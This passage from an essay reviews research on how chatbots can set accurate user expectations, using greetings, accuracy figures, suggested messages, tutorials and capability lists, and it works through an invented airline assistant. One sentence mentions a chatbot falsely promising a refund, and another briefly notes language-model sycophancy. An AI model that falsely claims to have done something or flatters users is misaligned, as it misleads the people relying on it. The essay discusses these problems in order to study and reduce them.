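|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it (people who never used it) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

So the descriptions that attracted people also made users less keen to continue. Khadpe and colleagues explain this much as the expectation confirmation model would, and add that people are less forgiving of a chatbot that sounded competent. Their averages suggest a slightly different account, in which high-competence descriptions left less room for a pleasant surprise rather than causing disappointment. Both groups found the chatbot more usable than they had expected, by 1.61 points after a low-competence description and 0.48 after a high-competence one.

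A real chatbot may well perform worse than a trained customer-support worker, but the experiment did not vary performance, so it can't show whether people would forgive a "toddler" chatbot that failed to book their flight. It also can't show who would have abandoned the chatbot, because the researchers discarded data from anyone who left the conversation midway. Everyone who said they intended to keep using it had finished the task.

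A further study of 120 people makes underselling look even less practical. It tested five warm descriptions of varying competence, each with about 20 people. Intention to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler differed significantly from any of the others. An airline is unlikely to introduce its chatbot as a toddler, and the study gives no good evidence that the more plausible "recent graduate" would do better than "trained professional".

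Simple multiplication shows the conflict between attracting and keeping users. Suppose 1,000 travellers see a flattering description, 500 try the chatbot and 60% of those come back, giving 300 returning users. If a modest description halves the number who try it to 250, even an 80% return rate gives only 200. To offset the halving, the return rate would have to double to 120%, which is impossible. The ratings in the experiment can't be converted into such percentages, so a company would have to measure both steps for its own chatbot.

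Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a description that makes the chatbot sound competent, then lowering their expectations as soon as the conversation starts, perhaps by having the chatbot introduce itself as a trainee. They did not test this. Such an introduction may suit an opening message better than an advertisement, because travellers have already opened the chat when they read it. But the airline would first have given them an impression of the chatbot that it knew was too favourable. Describing the chatbot accurately in both the advertisement and the greeting seems safer, and travellers would not have to work out which description to believe.

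Other experiments give reasons not to undersell a chatbot. In the 2026 study by Morabito and colleagues, people who read deflated descriptions still gave lower ratings after use. de Kock cites a 2024 study by Liebrecht and colleagues in which presenting a chatbot as an expert raised both expectations and satisfaction after a successful conversation. The results may differ because one study measured perceived intelligence, for example, while another measured intention to continue. The size of the surprise could also matter, as the assimilation-contrast model predicts, and users are likely to be very surprised when a chatbot described as a "toddler" books a holiday competently.

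Warmth had different effects from competence. People who had read a warm description wrote more (101 words on average, against 82), spent about four minutes longer with the chatbot and were more willing to cooperate with it. They were no more likely to say they would keep using it. They also tended to ask more questions about what the chatbot could do, which could help someone learn about a new assistant, but someone with a flight in an hour may not want the longer conversation.

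#### Companions, names and faces

Presenting an AI as a companion can change what people think it is. In a November 2024 experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three were under five minutes long and shared an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how the models learn from data.

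Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs, but they did affect trust and general feelings towards the models.

The effect on beliefs appeared again nine months later in a second study of 604 people, which also tested how participants used a model's answers to find facts. The machine video made them less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This is some of the best recent evidence that describing the technology can affect over-reliance as well as attitudes. But a five-minute video is a much stronger treatment than a greeting, and these videos described language models in general. The words "your travel companion" at the top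 of a chat window would probably have a smaller effect, if any.

A human name and face can also raise users' expectations of a chatbot. In the imagined camera purchases studied by Crolic and colleagues, participants expected more of a chatbot called Jamie, which had a face and spoke as "I", than of an "Automated Customer Service Center" (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7). The effect on their reactions depended on their mood. Angry participants were less satisfied with Jamie (2.09 stars out of 5, against 2.58) and, in another experiment, less willing to buy the camera (2.73 against 3.57 out of 7). Participants in a neutral mood showed no significant difference, and those who had imagined a sad situation were more satisfied with Jamie (2.53 stars against 1.90).

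Many people who open an airline's chatbot may already be upset because a flight has gone wrong, so a plain introduction is the safer default. The evidence against giving the chatbot only a name is weaker. When Jamie, the named chatbot, had no picture, ratings of the company fell between those for the other two versions and did not differ significantly from either.

### Stating what it can do

SlugBot, a chatbot built for Amazon's 2018 Alexa Prize competition, shows how a friendly greeting can promise too much. It opened with "I can talk to you about things you are interested in" and gave dinosaurs, music and comic books as examples. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) reports that SlugBot had material on 42 topics, which was a lot for a chatbot of that period but far fewer than people are interested in.

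The team asked 16 people to use SlugBot for 20 to 30 minutes and then describe the experience. One said the greeting had set expectations "very high". Several were disappointed that the chatbot could not make small talk about things like petrol prices or local restaurants. Bowden and colleagues think the greeting made the disappointment worse, but they did not compare it with another greeting, and participants also brought their own expectations. Those with little experience of Alexa tended to overestimate SlugBot.

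The wording still explains much of the problem. "Things you are interested in" invited users to raise any of their interests, which the designers could not know, but SlugBot could discuss only the material its designers had prepared. The three examples did not help users find that limit, because nothing about dinosaurs and comic books suggests that restaurants are excluded. Users were happier with SlugBot's games and stories, whose predictable structure made it clear what to say next.

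SlugBot's greeting would be close to the truth for today's general assistants, which can discuss dinosaurs, restaurants and almost anything else. But the same mistake is easy to make with a company's chatbot. "I can help with your trip" could cover refunds, hotel bookings, visas and lost luggage. The chatbot may talk fluently about all of these but be connected only to the airline's flight bookings.

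A useful statement of scope names actions, such as "move your flight to another day". The airline should choose these using evidence of what travellers get wrong about the chatbot. The statement should include tasks that the chatbot does well but travellers don't expect, and common requests that it can't fulfil. Tasks that travellers already judge correctly can come later. A complete list would be more accurate, but so long that many people would skip it.

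Even good information at the start won't answer every question. More than a fifth of the IBM employees discussed earlier still asked about Chip's abilities after watching a demonstration. The greeting has to prevent the most common and most serious mistakes and leave the rest to explanations during the conversation.

### Admitting weaknesses

Some companies have tried to lower expectations with a joke or an apology. Crolic and colleagues quote the greetings of Slack's chatbot, "I try to be helpful (But I'm still just a bot. Sorry!)", and Poncho, a weather chatbot, "I'm good at talking about the weather. Other stuff, not so good". Poncho's greeting is much more informative, because users learn from it what to ask about and what to avoid. By contrast, the hair-colour company Madison Reed called its chatbot a "genius", and T-Mobile gave its chatbot, Tinka, an IQ of 18,456.

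The warning that Crolic and colleagues tested was closer to Slack's. In one sentence, it told participants that the chatbot would do its best but that some situations were too complex for it, "so please don't get your hopes too high". The warning lowered expectations of the chatbot with a name and face from 5.34 to 3.73 out of 7, and of the plain one from 4.53 to 3.83. After the conversation, all four groups gave the chatbot similar ratings for effectiveness. As described earlier, the warning helped the company's rating only when the chatbot seemed human.

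The warning did not specify which situations were too complex, so, like the general warning considered earlier, it could make travellers doubt the chatbot on tasks it does well. A specific message such as "This assistant can't pay refunds" corrects the one mistaken belief and gives travellers no reason to doubt the chatbot's other abilities.

None of these experiments compared disclosing a specific weakness with disclosing a general one, so the case for being specific rests on this reasoning alone. The reasoning applies to tasks that the chatbot can never do. For tasks that it sometimes gets wrong, a designer might instead state its accuracy rate or display a permanent notice that it can make mistakes.

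Tone probably matters less than content, but repeated apologies can annoy some users. Several SlugBot users liked its habit of admitting that it was "not good" at certain things, which made it seem more personable, while others found the apologies tedious. Designers can use the greeting to state a limit once, in a neutral tone, and tell users where to go instead.

### Offering a human

Customers who fail with a chatbot often want to know whether a person can help, and when they find out may affect how they react. In *Chatbots and service failure*, Huang and Dootson (2022) studied 145 participants whose chatbot had failed them. Telling participants about a human employee late in the interaction made them more likely to respond with emotion-focused coping, which means dealing with one's feelings about a problem instead of the problem itself. This coping led to aggression towards the company.

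On this basis, *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, a press release from the Queensland University of Technology, advises companies to mention the option of talking to a human before anything has gone wrong. This is sensible advice, but the study found the opposite pattern among customers who felt they had participated heavily in the service. They were more likely to react with emotion and aggression when the offer came early. The release gives a speculative explanation, that these customers value a relationship with the company and may take an early offer as a sign that staff were available but the company did not think the customer worth the trouble.

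With only 145 participants and effects in opposite directions, the study is not enough to decide what an airline should do. The airline also can't know, when the greeting appears, how much each traveller will feel they have participated. The better reasons for an early offer are that it gives people whose requests the chatbot can't handle a way to get help without a failed attempt first, and that it may prevent the resignation that customers stuck in loops described to Zhang and colleagues.

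Offering a person in the opening message may lead more travellers to choose one at once, including some whom the chatbot could have helped in a minute. Crolic and colleagues point out that human agents are expensive and work under constraints of their own, so they will not always do better. An airline can limit these problems by putting the offer after the list of tasks, so that travellers first see what the chatbot can do. It should also state when staff are available, so that the offer does not create another false expectation.

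### A greeting rewritten

Imagine that the airline's chatbot, with a smiling cartoon face, currently opens like this:

> Hi, I'm Skye, your personal travel genius! I can help with anything to do with your trip.

It could instead begin:

> You're chatting with the airline's AI assistant. It can move your flight to another day or send you a new boarding pass. It can't pay you a refund, but you can ask for one with the refund form. The assistant often gets baggage fees wrong, so please check them in the fee table. To reach a person, type "staff". Staff reply between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

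The first sentence identifies the chatbot as an AI before the traveller has typed anything, as Article 50 requires. The new message drops the name, the face and the word "genius" because they raise expectations without helping anyone use the chatbot, and because angry customers reacted badly to a human-like one. It replaces "I" with "it" for the same reasons, though no experiment described here tested the pronoun separately. If the airline wants to keep the name Skye for its brand, the evidence provides no strong reason to drop it.

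The two tasks replace "anything to do with your trip", which has the same fault as SlugBot's greeting. Many travellers want to change a flight, and the chatbot does this well. It sends boarding passes just as well, but the traveller in the earlier example didn't expect it to, so this task is the most likely to go unused if the greeting leaves it out.

The opening message includes a sentence about refunds because the same traveller expected the chatbot to pay them. The link to the refund form matters as much as the correction, since someone who learns only that the chatbot can't help still needs a way to get the refund.

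The sentence about baggage fees is honest but awkward, because a wrong fee could cost a traveller money at the airport. Writing it may well lead the airline to ask why the chatbot answers these questions at all. The airline would do better to have the chatbot show the official fee table whenever someone asks about baggage, and then delete the warning.

The opening message ends by offering help from staff and giving their hours, so travellers see this option after the tasks the chatbot can do but before any failure.

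The new greeting is several times longer than the old one, and some travellers will not finish reading it. The refund sentence could appear when someone types "refund", but that would be too late for a traveller who skips the refund form because they expect to sort everything out in the chat later. The airline could test a shorter version with only the first two sentences and the offer of staff.

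Before a full field trial, it can check cheaply whether the greeting corrects beliefs. It shows each version to a different group of new users and asks them to predict how often the chatbot will succeed at each task. The results might look like this:

| Task | Measured success | Prediction after old greeting | Prediction after new greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a flight to the next day | 95% | 90% | 95% |
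| Pay a refund | 0% | 85% | 5% |
| State the correct baggage fee | 70% | 95% | 50% |
| Send a new copy of the boarding pass | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Explain the rules for flying with a cat | 75% | 80% | 35% |

In this example, the average size of the error falls from 31 points to 13, so the new greeting is better overall. But predictions about the cat are much worse, because the greeting doesn't mention pets and readers took its two tasks as a complete list. Any greeting that names particular tasks carries this risk, so the test should always include tasks that the greeting leaves out. The airline could add that the assistant also answers questions about travel rules, preferably after improving its answers about pets, and then rerun the test.

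## Showing accuracy, examples and controls before first use

A greeting that lists tasks tells users what a chatbot does, but little about how often it succeeds. A designer could add an accuracy figure, worked examples or a setting to adjust. Kocielnik and colleagues tested all three on an assistant that looked for meeting requests in email, not on a chatbot. Its users never had to work out what to ask, and they could check its decisions by reading the email. Someone who asks a chatbot about baggage fees usually can't check the answer that way.

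### An assistant that was right half the time

The assistant worked inside a copy of Microsoft Outlook's web inbox. When it detected a request such as "Let's meet 3:30pm on Friday", it highlighted the sentence and offered a shortcut that filled in the date and time. If it missed a request, the user had to enter the meeting by hand.

The researchers wanted the assistant to perform worse than people expected, so that there would be inflated expectations to correct. People in a pretest expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50%. They then designed three introductions, one for each way people form beliefs about a product.

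The first stated the assistant's accuracy with a half-filled gauge, the figure 50% and a sentence of explanation. The second aimed to build understanding by showing four sentences, ranging from an obvious meeting request to one that obviously wasn't, with the telling words highlighted and the assistant's classification beside each. The assistant arguably got one wrong, classifying "Can we discuss in the morning?" as an unlikely request. The third gave people some experience of control through a slider. At one end the assistant would make fewer detections and might miss some requests, and at the other it would make more and might highlight sentences that weren't requests.

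The first study tested whether these designs changed expectations. In it, 150 people tried the assistant on four emails and estimated its accuracy, then saw one of six combinations of the designs and estimated again. The analysis covers the 116 who could correctly say what they had just seen.

People who had seen the gauge gave an average estimate of 6.77, compared with 7.92 for those who had not. The answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, but the paper doesn't state how it numbered them. The averages mean about 68% and 79% if 0% counted as 0, or about 58% and 69% if it counted as 1. The first reading is more likely, because estimates before the introductions averaged about 7.5 and the pretest average was 75%.

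The gauge only partly worked. People told that the assistant was right half the time still expected it to be right about 68% of the time, down from 77% before they saw the gauge. Perhaps the assistant had done well on the four practice emails, or perhaps people doubted that anyone would release such a poor product. The effect on real users would probably be smaller, since the analysis excluded people who hadn't noticed what was on the page.

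Everyone who didn't see the gauge saw the worked examples, and their estimates rose slightly, from about 74% to 79%. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better (5.90 out of 7, against 5.44 without them), but the researchers didn't test that understanding, for example by asking people to predict which sentences the assistant would get wrong. Designers can't count on an explanation to lower expectations.

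The slider raised people's sense of control from 4.67 to 5.62 out of 7, while the gauge slightly reduced it.

### Equal accuracy, unequal impressions

For the second study, the researchers recruited 400 new people and analysed 325. Each used the assistant to deal with 20 emails, in one of two versions that made the same number of mistakes but of different kinds. Precision is the share of highlighted emails that really contained a request, and recall is the share of real requests that the assistant highlighted:

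precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

| | High-recall version | High-precision version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted (true positives) | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails left alone (true negatives) | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests (false negatives) | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
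| Precision | 5 ÷ 13 = 38.5% | 5 ÷ 7 = 71.4% |
| Recall | 5 ÷ 7 = 71.4% | 5 ÷ 13 = 38.5% |
| Users' estimate of accuracy after use | 7.09 | 5.75 |
| Acceptance after use, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People thought the high-recall version was about 13 percentage points more accurate than the version with fewer false alarms, and they were more willing to use it. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the opposite preference, as had many designers. The researchers suggest that ignoring a false alarm is easier than reading more carefully for missed requests and entering those meetings by hand.

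That is plausible, but the table shows that the high-recall group's 20 emails contained 7 real meeting requests, while the high-precision group's contained 13. The high-precision group therefore had more meetings to arrange as well as less help arranging them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The wording of the question may also have affected the estimates. Its scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meeting", which sounds more like recall than overall accuracy. The high-recall group's estimate of about 71% almost exactly matches that version's recall, so these people may have been estimating recall rather than overestimating accuracy. Published accuracy figures can cause the same confusion, because users can't tell from "right 50% of the time" whether to look out for false alarms or missed detections.

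### Whether preparation improved acceptance

The second study also tested whether the introductions made people more accepting of the assistant. Acceptance was the average of five ratings: whether people would use the assistant, would recommend it, and found it helpful, productive and not annoying. The researchers dropped the groups that had seen a combination of designs, because those people had started with different levels of acceptance. This left 119 people who had seen a single design and 44 who had seen none.

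Overall, seeing a design made no significant difference to acceptance (5.40 with one, 5.25 without), but the results differed between the two versions. With the high-recall version, acceptance did not differ significantly between people who had seen a design (5.57) and those who hadn't (6.02). With the high-precision version, acceptance was significantly higher among people who had seen a design (5.23 against 4.56), and their satisfaction was also higher (4.43 against 3.86, p = 0.05).

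Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that preparation helps when a system falls short of expectations and is unnecessary when it doesn't. This agrees with the expectation confirmation model, but the evidence is limited. Only 23 people used the high-precision version without an introduction, and the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the effect of preparation differed between the versions.

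The groups are smaller still for the individual designs. With the high-precision version, acceptance fell during the task by 0.81 points among people who had seen none of the designs, 0.29 among the 16 who had seen the gauge and 0.17 among the 18 who had used the slider. Only the slider's effect was significant at the 5% level, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Moving the slider also apparently changed nothing during the task, because the researchers had fixed each version's mistakes in advance, so a product that copied this design would give users a new false belief about what the slider does.

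Higher acceptance of the high-precision version may not be a good result. That version missed 8 of 13 meeting requests, and people who rate it higher aren't necessarily better at noticing what it missed. The introductions had no significant effect on how accurately people handled the emails or how long they took. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 100 travellers a baggage fee and gets 30 of them wrong. An accuracy gauge might raise average satisfaction from 4.6 to 5.2 without preventing any unexpected charges at the airport, because travellers would still accept 25 of the 30 wrong fees, as they did before.

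### Telling people where an AI fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behavior descriptions", which state how an AI performs on a particular kind of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They measured people's decisions as well as their opinions.

The 225 participants each did one of three jobs: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. A third of them worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw descriptions of where the AI was weak. All participants with an AI read beforehand that it was 90% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 73% (22 of 30), because the researchers had scripted it to get 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 2 of 5 in one weak category and 1 of 5 in another. In the bird task, the weak categories were a pair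 of similar wrens and a pair of similar woodpeckers.

The descriptions appeared beside the cases they applied to, not in an introduction, so the experiment is better evidence about what to tell people than about when to tell them.

People with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone on reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and on birds (0 to 16 points). They did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without descriptions. There was also no difference on satellite images, which people could already label with about 90% accuracy.

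The woodpeckers provide the clearest evidence that descriptions reduced over-reliance. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. Adding the descriptions removed this harm. The descriptions had no significant effect with the wrens.

The descriptions also failed to help with the groups of reviews that the AI often got wrong, even though participants only had to reverse its answer. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time about reviews with several exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants evidently didn't work this out, and Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions did not make it clear enough what to do. A warning that the airline's chatbot gets 30% of baggage fees wrong has the same weakness. An instruction to "check the fee table" would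 tell the traveller how to avoid the mistake.

The descriptions helped people avoid some errors but had no significant effect on how much they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. In the scheduling study, acceptance rose in one version without any improvement in the work. A designer who measured only opinions would have chosen the gauge over the descriptions.

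### Why one percentage doesn't describe a chatbot

The scheduling assistant had one job, so a single accuracy figure had a clear meaning. A chatbot with several jobs can succeed at very different rates on each. The chatbot in the invented airline example averages 67% across five jobs, but it succeeds at 95% of flight changes, 95% of boarding passes, 75% of questions about cats, 70% of baggage questions and 0% of refunds.

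Suppose a gauge displays 67% and a traveller applies it to every task. The traveller's predictions are then wrong by 28, 67, 3, 28 and 8 points, or about 27 on average. This is better than the original 42 points, but the traveller now thinks the chatbot will probably pay a refund and has some doubt that it can change a flight.

The figure also depends on what people happen to be asking. If 60% of requests are flight changes and the other four tasks make up 10% each, the chatbot's success rate is

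0.6 × 95 + 0.1 × (0 + 70 + 95 + 75) = 81%.

If a storm cancels flights and half of all requests become refund requests, with the rest divided equally, it is

0.5 × 0 + 0.125 × (95 + 70 + 95 + 75) ≈ 42%.

The chatbot hasn't changed, and neither have a particular traveller's chances of getting a boarding pass.

An accuracy figure is harder to give for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list all its tasks or say how much each should count. Some tasks, such as writing a wedding toast, have no correct answer. Developers can measure success on a fixed set of test questions, but users would then have to judge how closely their own request resembles those questions. Vafa and colleagues found that people often generalise badly from one kind of question to another. The figure would also go out of date whenever the company changed the model.

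Separate figures for a few important tasks make more sense. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only failures that are common or serious, in simple terms that tell people what to do. (A confidence level shown with each answer is another option, with problems of its own.)

### Suggested messages

Many chatbots display a few example requests that users can send or adapt, such as "Move my flight to Tuesday". In *How to Guide Task-oriented Chatbot Users, and When*, Yeh, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared such examples with written rules, such as which date format to use and which details to put first.

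The researchers gave 126 people in Taiwan 12 travel and cinema bookings to make with chatbots built on IBM's Watson software, in two rounds of six. Nine groups of 14 saw examples, rules or nothing. Some groups saw the guidance when they first opened the chatbot and others at the start of each task. (The remaining groups saw it only after a failure or when they asked for help.)

| Guidance | Breakdowns per task, first round | Second round | Seconds per task, first round | Second round |
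|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.30 | 85 | 68 |
| Examples on opening | 0.18 | 0.40 | 76 | 71 |
| Rules on opening | 0.28 | 0.27 | 80 | 57 |
| Examples at each task | 0.12 | 0.16 | 70 | 59 |
| Rules at each task | 0.17 | 0.12 | 85 | 60 |

These averages cover only successfully completed tasks. Examples helped straight away, particularly at the start of a task. People given examples completed an average of 5.79 of the first six tasks, compared with 5.00 for people with no guidance. This was the only significant difference from the unguided group in the number of tasks completed.

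People who saw examples on opening the chatbot learned the least, and had more breakdowns in the second round than in the first. All of them reported seeing the examples, but many participants considered such text clutter and skipped it, and one compared it to spam. Those who wanted to use an example later had to keep scrolling up to find it. Of the 56 people in the four example groups, 16 tended to copy the whole example and change the details, which saved effort but didn't require them to understand why it worked.

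Rules took longer to absorb but led to more improvement. Even so, participants generally preferred examples at the start of a task, and 71% ranked this among their three favourites of the nine options. Rules shown when the chatbot opened made some people feel they had to pass a test before it would help them. Wu, Yeh and colleagues (2021) found much the same preferences in *Exploring Users' Preferences for Chatbot's Guidance Type and Timing*, an early report on the first 24 participants.

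Each group had only 14 people and there were many comparisons between groups, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Yeh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people ordered food through a voice interface. Performance did not differ significantly between automatic and on-demand guidance, although participants thought automatic guidance would help on first use.

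The rules in this experiment are mostly obsolete. A chatbot built on a current language model will understand "next Tuesday" without instructions on date formats. Suggested messages are still useful, mainly for showing which tasks are possible. The airline could display "Send me a new boarding pass" when a traveller opens the chat from the check-in page. The traveller may want this overlooked function at that point, and is more likely to read the suggestion there than in a long greeting.

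People may treat the suggestions as the limit of what the chatbot can do, as the readers of the imagined greeting did with its two tasks. Copying may also become a habit, since the users studied by Zhu and colleagues tended to keep their early phrasing. Changing the suggestions between visits might help with both problems. The airline should also test every suggestion regularly, because if one fails, the company itself has misled the user about what the chatbot can do.

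Newer research on suggestions doesn't settle whether they correct users' beliefs. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) tested them with 30 people writing with AI, who had to see at least one suggestion before they could submit a request. But the study examined whether people felt the writing was their own. Making travellers look at suggestions before asking about a cancelled flight would probably just annoy them.

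A preview can show how a chatbot is likely to behave. In *Neural Transparency*, some of the people designing a chatbot saw a visual preview of its personality before talking to it. They sent about as many messages as people without the preview (8.2 against 9.1) and tried about as many versions of their instructions (1.6 in both groups). So the preview didn't noticeably discourage people from using the chatbot or lead them to revise their instructions more.

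### Short tutorials

A tutorial can explain more than a greeting, if people are willing to sit through it. *BigBlueBot* (2019), an IBM project, turned the tutorial into a game in which players talked to two chatbots designed to misunderstand them. Either the player or the chatbot had to repair the conversation. The game explained that such chatbots match each message to one of a set of intentions, and taught players how to avoid and repair breakdowns.

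In an online evaluation with 88 people, players learned these strategies, felt empathy for the chatbots and wanted to use chatbots in future. IBM's summary mentions no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the game contributed to these results. Empathy is also a questionable goal for a disclosure, because it may lead a traveller to forgive an airline's chatbot for quoting the wrong baggage fee, but the traveller still has to pay the correct fee.

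The lesson about matching intentions no longer describes most new assistants, and recent tutorials explain language models instead. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, while 133 in a control group received other material on AI. The first group rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards (55.2 against 51.4). Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the first and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The researchers suggest this may be because both groups' material discussed AI's limitations. If so, a plain account of the limitations may lower trust about as much as a role-play. But, as with a general warning, people may also doubt correct answers.

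Results on behaviour are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 preprint which, according to its title, found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. These results may not conflict, since lessons differ in length and content, but a company can't assume that a two-minute video will make its customers check answers.

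Finding out would require scoring people's decisions. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk et al., 2026) did this in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. All participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy, then a second video that differed between groups. The experimental group's second video taught five ways of questioning the model. Participants then ranked items in survival scenarios with GPT-4o's help, and the researchers compared both the participants' rankings and the model's advice with experts' rankings. Scoring the two separately can show whether someone did badly because the advice was poor or because they handled good advice badly.

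Tutorials are most realistic where people have a reason to complete them, such as at school or in a new job. Someone who has opened an airline's chatbot to change a flight is unlikely to watch a video first.

### A list of present and absent functions

A list of functions is quicker to read than a tutorial and can stay on the screen throughout the conversation. MITRE's *Chatbot Accessibility Playbook* advises designers to tell users which commands are available and when. It also suggests asking users to sort a chatbot's capabilities into "critical", "useful" and "other". The results would help an airline decide which functions to put at the top of its list, alongside those that travellers misjudge.

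For the airline, the list might look like this:

| Request | In this chat | Where else to go |
|---|---|---|
| Move a flight to another day | Yes | "My bookings" page |
| Send a new boarding pass | Yes | Check-in desk |
| Pay a refund | No | Refund form |
| Book a hotel | No | Hotel's own website |
| Explain baggage fees | Yes, but often wrong | Official fee table |
| Answer other questions about travel rules | Yes, but check before you fly | Staff, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. |

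The "No" rows are the most important difference from an ordinary menu. A traveller who doesn't see refunds on a menu may conclude that the airline forgot to list them, or that the chatbot will handle them if asked. The last row should reduce the opposite mistake of assuming that the chatbot can do nothing else.

A general-purpose assistant can't list every task it can do, but it could show whether it can search the web, run code, remember earlier chats, read the user's calendar, send email or make payments. These facts depend on the product and account and are much easier to state correctly than an overall accuracy rate. They also correspond closely to the mistakes O'Brien and colleagues found in the WildChat logs, such as assuming the assistant could open web pages.

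The software should generate this list from the assistant's actual connections and permissions, not from the language model's description of them. It should update the list when those connections or permissions change, for example when a user switches off web search or an employer blocks access to a set of documents.

A list of abilities can be accurate and still mislead users. For example, "Can read your files" is true even of an assistant that misses a clause when it reads a long contract. If a function often fails in a particular way, the list needs a short description of the failure and what users can do about it.

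Jain (2020), in *Making Chatbots More Transparent and Applicable to New Demographics*, added a panel called Convey to the top of a shoe-shopping chatbot. The panel showed what the chatbot had inferred or assumed about the user's request, and let the user correct it. The 16 people who tried the chatbot with and without the panel preferred having it, and found the chatbot easier, faster and less mentally demanding to use with it. But the panel didn't show what the chatbot could do, so the study only suggests that people will tolerate a panel that stays visible and use it when it helps with what they are doing.

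The airline could test its list with the same prediction test it used for its greeting, and then compare how people with and without the list handle real tasks. A useful list should lead fewer people to request refunds in the chat, and more people to request boarding passes and check their baggage fees. If the list makes people happier with the chatbot but changes none of these behaviors, its success is as limited as that of the gauge in the scheduling study.

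## Explaining limits during the conversation and after a failure

A list of functions helps only the travellers who read it. The others discover a limit when they run into it, and the chatbot can explain it then. They have a reason to read this explanation because it concerns something they want. But they have already wasted some effort, and the chatbot has to detect that something has gone wrong.

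### Before a problem or after it

*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations given at the start of a conversation with explanations given after a problem, using a robot waiter in a mock restaurant. Each of 120 participants had three spoken conversations with the robot, which seated them and took their order. For one group, the robot began by saying that it would seat them and take their order, and that it might have trouble understanding them, in which case they should repeat themselves. For another group, it explained only after detecting a problem, by telling guests what it had heard and what it had expected. For the rest, it just apologised and asked again when there was a problem.

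The researchers analysed 113 participants. The ratings come from after the first conversation.

| | No explanation | Explanation after a problem | Explanation in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to use the robot again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in its performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
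| Words per utterance, first conversation | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |
| One-word utterances, all conversations | 10.6% | 13.3% | 7.7% |

Guests who heard the explanation in advance enjoyed the conversation more than those who heard none, and were more willing to use the robot again. The published test statistic for willingness, F = 1.48, is too small to be significant, but it may be a misprint, since the averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 5. Guests who heard the explanation after a problem did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

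That comparison may be unfair to the later explanation. In a random sample of ten conversations per group, the robot that explained after problems misunderstood guests seven times, compared with five for the one that explained in advance and three for the one that gave no explanation. It also raised problems that didn't matter. When one guest asked it to be quick, it agreed but then asked what "find 500" meant, a phrase it had misheard. When it heard nothing, it detected no problem and so gave no explanation.

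Fabricated compliance causes the same difficulty, because a chatbot that has falsely promised a refund has detected no problem to explain.

Knowing about the robot's weakness also seemed to affect how guests dealt with it. In the five lowest-rated conversations from each group, guests who had heard the explanation in advance tended to repeat themselves when the robot didn't respond, often with visible frustration, while those who had heard no explanation tended to wait, looking confused. The explanation apparently helped guests know what to do but didn't make the problem less annoying.

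*Transparent Conversational Agents* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people knew what a spoken recipe assistant could do, which the restaurant study hadn't tested for its robot. The researchers recruited 56 people and analysed data from 52, each of whom had three conversations with one of two versions. The basic version asked people to repeat anything it hadn't understood. The other told them what it had understood and what it had expected. After someone had added three ingredients one at a time, it also mentioned that they could add several at once.

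After each conversation, participants judged whether the assistant had each of six abilities, two of which it lacked. They gained a point for a correct belief, lost one for an incorrect belief and got nothing for "I do not know", so scores could range from −6 to 6.

| Version | After first conversation | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.65 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| With explanations | 2.38 | 2.46 | 3.73 |

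Both groups' mental models improved significantly with practice, but the explanations made no significant difference to them and didn't improve ratings of the conversation. But people who received explanations spoke in longer sentences (5.61 words against 4.80), as the restaurant guests did after the advance explanation. So longer sentences are not good evidence that users understand what a system can do.

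Explanations may still be useful despite this result. With about 26 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of one point. The six abilities also came from a list of 22 that didn't include adding several ingredients at once, so participants got no credit for learning the feature the assistant had pointed out.

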